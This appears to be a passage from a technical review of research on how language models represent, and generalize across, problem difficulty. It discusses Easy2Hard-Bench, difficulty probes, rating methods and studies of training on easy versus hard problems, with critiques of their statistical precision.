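In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used Easy2Hard-Bench to test whether models represent difficulty internally. As a model reads a problem, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes, which predict a problem's rating from a weighted sum of these activations. They trained probes for 60 models, using 500 problems per dataset, and tested each probe on problems left out of its training.

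The best probes had rank correlations with the ratings of 0.88 for E2H-AMC, 0.81 for E2H-Codeforces and 0.58 for E2H-GSM8K. Larger models generally gave better probes, but the improvement with size was weakest for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how difficult problems are for people much better than how difficult they are for other models.

The two kinds of rating are hard to compare because they apply to different problems. E2H-AMC covers a much wider range of mathematics than GSM8K, so differences in difficulty within GSM8K are harder to detect, no matter who or what supplies the ratings. The GSM8K ratings are also fairly uncertain, which limits how well any probe can predict them.

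E2H-AMC ratings depend heavily on which contest a problem comes from. A probe could score well by recognizing the style of an HMMT problem without detecting how hard it is. The results for small models fit this explanation. A model with only half a billion parameters reached 0.84 on E2H-AMC, close to the best result from models over a hundred times larger, but only 0.57 on E2H-Codeforces. Testing the probes on problems from a single contest would help separate style from difficulty.

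Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model's accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The E2H-AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while the E2H-GSM8K probes lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell think this suggests that ratings derived from models become outdated as models improve. But the training problems came from MATH, which is much more like the AMC than GSM8K, so the subject matter could explain the result just as well.

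In another experiment, they altered the same model's activations along the direction the E2H-AMC probe associated with difficulty. Shifting them towards "easy" raised accuracy and shortened the answers, partly because the model stopped repeating itself. This is better evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, though not necessarily that it represents difficulty.

### Newer methods

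Several works from 2026 address weaknesses in this kind of rating. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses IRT, but for most of its 25 benchmarks it relies on 12 models, chosen to range from weak to strong, with up to 32 attempts at each question. It checks that the ratings remain stable when a model is left out, and it rewrites questions to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to estimate discrimination, guessing and a ceiling on success as well as difficulty. Its method predicts 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with about 72% for conventional ways of fitting the same formula, but a neural version that estimates only difficulty reaches 79.7%, so the extra parameters add little to prediction. *EIP* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores questions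 and models together, raising a question's difficulty when a model fails it, and reports 90% agreement with human judgments. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) instead uses written rubrics to rate how much of particular abilities, such as attention or verbal comprehension, a question requires. These ratings don't depend on which models were tested, but they require a theory of what makes a question hard, which Easy2Hard-Bench was designed to avoid.

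## How models perform and generalize across difficulty

### Six models tested in 2024

Ding and colleagues tested six of the strongest language models available in spring 2024. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were closed models, which outsiders could use only through an online service. Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 1.5 110B were free to download, and Ding's team ran compressed versions of them.

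Scoring depended on the dataset. On E2H-AMC, an automated checker compared the model's final answer with the correct one and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't parse the formula. On E2H-Codeforces, the score was the average share of test cases that a model's program passed. A program that failed one case in ten still earned 0.9, though it would have failed the problem in a contest. On E2H-Lichess, the model had to give the correct move in either of two chess notations.

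For the three older benchmarks, Easy2Hard-Bench follows the Open LLM Leaderboard's procedure, which puts several solved examples in the prompt (25 for ARC, 5 for the other two). On ARC and Winogrande, the procedure requires the model's probability for each option. The closed models didn't provide these probabilities, so only the three open models have results on these two datasets.

Two of the prompts may have lowered the scores. The programming prompt required finished code without explanations or comments, which left the models little room to reason first. The chess prompt printed in the paper is for finding a move that gives immediate checkmate, but checkmate is only one of four puzzle categories in E2H-Lichess. If every puzzle used that wording, it misdirected the models on puzzles such as the knight trade.

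Accuracy generally fell as the difficulty ratings rose, and the human-rated sets were harder for the models than the older benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about equally good at competition mathematics. On GSM8K, the models' accuracy differed more on the harder problems, with Claude 3 Opus's falling most gradually and Qwen 1.5 110B's most steeply. On ARC and Winogrande, the open models had similar accuracy at every difficulty.

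Chess was the main exception. GPT-4-Turbo did best on the easier puzzles, but Claude 3 Opus did better on the harder ones, and its accuracy rose with difficulty over part of the range. Ding and colleagues suggest that Claude 3 Opus's training data contained more chess, which could explain a high overall score but not why its accuracy would rise as the puzzles got harder.

These scores are now of historical interest. By late 2026, the best models could solve mathematics far harder than anything in E2H-AMC.

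### Whether falling accuracy supports the ratings

On the human-rated sets, language models are less accurate on problems with higher ratings. This is independent evidence that the ratings measure difficulty, because they came from people's results rather than from models'.

Difficulty may not be the only cause, however. E2H-AMC shares problems with MATH, including some from the easier contests, the AMC 8 and AMC 10. If a model saw these problems in training, its accuracy on easy problems would be higher. Repeating the test without the shared problems would show how large this effect is.

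For the model-rated sets, the fall in accuracy is partly a result of how the ratings were made. A GSM8K problem has a high rating because many language models got it wrong, so six more language models would be expected to tend to get it wrong too. The result still shows that the ratings apply to stronger models than most of those on the leaderboard. The Qwen3 test by Kordi and colleagues provides cleaner evidence of this.

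### Training at one difficulty and testing at others

To study easy-to-hard generalization, Ding and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, further training on example problems with their answers. They divided the training problems into seven bins by difficulty rating and also drew a random set of the same size from all difficulties.

They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and tested every copy on problems of all difficulties. At each test difficulty, they subtracted the accuracy of the copy trained on the random set, a mixture of difficulties, from the accuracy of each other copy. A value of +5 for easy training and hard testing would mean that the copy trained on easy problems scored five percentage points higher on hard problems than the copy trained on the random set. They interpolated between the seven training levels to draw a continuous heat map, with training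 difficulty on one axis and test difficulty on the other.

For mathematics, Easy2Hard-Bench used GPT-3.5-Turbo. It swapped the training and evaluation parts of E2H-AMC to get more training problems, about 372 per set. From E2H-GSM8K, it held back 359 problems for testing and divided the other 960 into eight sets of 120.

The chess experiments used a small GPT-2 model that its developers had trained on a million Lichess games. The model writes each move as three symbols for the piece, its starting square and its destination, and a move counted as correct only if all three matched. The paper doesn't give the size of the chess sets, but dividing the training puzzles equally into eight would put almost 9,000 in each.

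In all three datasets, the gains were largest where training and test difficulty matched. On E2H-AMC and E2H-GSM8K, training on harder problems generalized worse, and models trained on the hardest problems did much worse than the one trained on a mixture of difficulties. The chess model's gains extended further from its training difficulty. Ding and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning works poorly on complex problems as difficulty rises, and call for better training methods.

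Subtracting the random-set result shows whether training on one difficulty works better than training on a mixture. It doesn't show whether training helped at all, because a copy may be better or worse than the original GPT-3.5-Turbo whether its value is positive or negative.

### How far to trust the heat maps

Ding and colleagues trained only once on each difficulty bin. According to the appendix, they trained twice on random sets and averaged the results, though the main text gives one run. Results can vary somewhat between fine-tuning runs of the same model, and a single run can't show by how much.

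The test sets add more noise. A seventh of the 359 GSM8K test problems is about 51. If a model solves 75% of them, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 51) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points. The heat map plots a difference between two models, which can be noisier still, so a gain of 5 points in one part of it could easily be chance. The same calculation gives about 4 points for E2H-AMC at 50% accuracy, and about 2 for chess if the authors used all 5,000 evaluation puzzles.

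The interpolated surface passes exactly through every measured value, so it keeps this noise, and a chance result appears as a smooth hill or valley. The pattern along the diagonal is more believable than any single hill because it appears in three datasets.

On E2H-AMC, though, contest style could explain the pattern, because a copy of the model trained on the matching bin has practised the style and topics of the same contest. Contest style could also explain the success of Lugoloobi and Russell's probes.

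The poor results from training on hard problems may also be due to the solutions used in training. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model's accuracy fell well below its starting level. They replaced those solutions with correct ones written by language models. If GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained on the human-written solutions in E2H-AMC, it may have had the same problem, perhaps especially with long olympiad-style arguments.

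The chess comparison is the weakest part of the experiment because the model, the subject and probably the amount of data all differ. The chess model's wider gains could come from its specialized training, from chess itself or from having many more examples. Training it on bins of 120 puzzles would be an easy way to test whether the number of examples explains the gains.

### Other experiments on easy and hard training data

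Other researchers' conclusions seem to conflict. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples were usually 70% to 100% as useful as hard ones for answering hard questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a model with human supervision on easy problems only, and it outperformed a model fine-tuned on all difficulty levels. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, got the best results by training on the hardest tenth of their problems. Kordi and colleagues found that training helped mainly on problems close in difficulty to the training problems, much as Ding and colleagues had.

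| Work | Training | What determines difficulty | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | People's or language models' results | Training on mixed difficulties |
| Hase and colleagues | Examples in the prompt, or light fine-tuning | Mostly human measures, such as school grade | No examples, and hard examples |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | MATH's five levels | Fine-tuning on all levels |
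| Pikus and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | The model's own success rate | The model before training |
| Kordi and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Results of thousands of language models | The model before training |

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Hase and colleagues measure the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones recover:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

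Each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions after it is given easy examples, hard examples or none. Suppose a model scores 20% with no examples, 36% with easy ones and 40% with hard ones. Easy examples then recover 16 of the 20 points, or 80%. If a mixture of difficulties gives 39%, the method of Ding and colleagues would also correctly record a loss of 3 points for the same easy examples, because it compares them with the mixture.

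### Bringing out an ability the model already has

In their main experiments, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K as a whole, eight randomly chosen examples raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. A model can't learn arithmetic from eight word problems, so the examples must mostly have brought out an ability it already had. Easy examples can plausibly do this almost as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues give the same explanation. They add that the examples do more than show the answer format, since trivially simple examples in the right format worked less well.

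The estimates vary widely in precision. For ARC questions sorted by school grade, easy examples recovered 96% of the benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 points. The figure was 79% plus or minus 60 points for GSM8K, and 72% plus or minus 93 points for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions. The StrategyQA result is therefore compatible with no benefit from easy examples.

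Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples 57%. This fits the diagonal pattern, although the decline is small for such a large gap in schooling.

Kordi and colleagues started with seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, that could already follow instructions, so training examples had less untapped ability to bring out. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty bins and fine-tuned each model on one bin at a time. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much less well from the sixth bin upwards. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions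 below its level before fine-tuning. Training on GSM8K transferred moderately well in the Qwen models and hardly at all in the Llama models.

The broad pattern was similar in all seven models, so it is better supported than the heat maps from single models. But Kordi and colleagues also used one random seed, and their GSM8K bins contained only about 132 problems each. Because they trained and tested on the same bins, they had to leave out the cases where training and test difficulty matched exactly, so their best results are for adjacent bins.

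The ARC results fit both accounts. Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on any bin changed accuracy very little. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, ten examples raised overall accuracy only from 85.9% to 91.8%. When training adds so little accuracy, easy and hard data can't differ much in how much they help.

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human measures of difficulty. If "hard" questions include many that models answer easily, transfer to them will look better than it is. Their ten bins also separate the extremes more clearly than two or three would. But human difficulty measures can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and still found high recovery. The difference between a base model and one already trained to follow instructions seems at least as likely a cause, and running both on the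 same bins could test this.

### Learning to judge solutions

Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on a test of all levels after ordinary fine-tuning on the easy levels alone, compared with 35.4% after training on all five levels.

They then trained a reward model, which scores solutions, on the easy levels, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning guided by these scores reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for fine-tuning on all levels and 33.0% for the best earlier result from reinforcement learning.

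Most of this improvement was on easy problems. Compared with fine-tuning on the easy levels alone, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the second gain is about three problems. Fine-tuning on all levels scored 13.7% on the hard problems, and the differences among the three hard-problem scores could be due to chance. There is no sign that leaving hard problems out of training hurt performance on them, and only weak evidence that reinforcement learning improved it.

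The evidence was clearer when Sun and colleagues used the reward model to choose among many candidate solutions. Weighting the candidates' votes by its scores beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Models may therefore generalize to harder problems better when judging solutions than when writing them.

### Why reinforcement learning favours harder problems

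Pikus and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times. GRPO gives each attempt a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, then subtracts the group's average. If three of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375, so the model learns to favour the correct ones. If all eight are correct, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

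When a model trains on easy problems, its answers soon stop being a mixture of right and wrong. Only 3.7% of Qwen3-4B's training steps on the easiest tenth of GSM8K had such a mixture, compared with 34.1% on the hardest tenth. Across three models, training on the hardest tenth raised test accuracy by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth.

Using a random tenth of the problems raised accuracy by 29 to 36 points, only 1 to 5 fewer than using the hardest tenth. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against using only the easiest problems than for using only the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weaker at GSM8K, gained 36.5 points even from the easiest tenth, compared with 40.3 from the hardest.

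These results show little about transfer between difficulties, because the GSM8K test included problems of all difficulties. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder problems from the 2025 AIME, with eight attempts at each. The original model solved five, and the model trained on the hardest tenth solved six.

Pikus and colleagues also define "hard" differently. They sorted GSM8K problems by how often the model itself solved them in five attempts, so their hardest problems are still school arithmetic. The hardest bin of E2H-AMC contains olympiad-level problems that GPT-3.5-Turbo might never solve. Supervised fine-tuning can use such problems because it supplies the answers, but in reinforcement learning a model gets no reward from a problem it always fails. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) addresses this limit by rewriting hard problems into more manageable forms. In *Chart-RL* (2026),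 which trained models to read charts, accuracy on the useful hard tasks started at about 20%. Training on these tasks raised one benchmark score from about 35 to 41, while training on easy tasks lowered it slightly.

Five attempts are also too few to measure difficulty precisely. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it will fail all five attempts and the problem will look impossible. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how many attempts a reliable label needs, and finds that models improve with training on some problems previously described as unlearnable, at about a third of the normal rate.

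*POPE* (2026) tested easy-to-hard transfer in reinforcement learning more directly by adding 256 easy problems to a training set of 256 hard ones. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below a model trained only on the hard problems.
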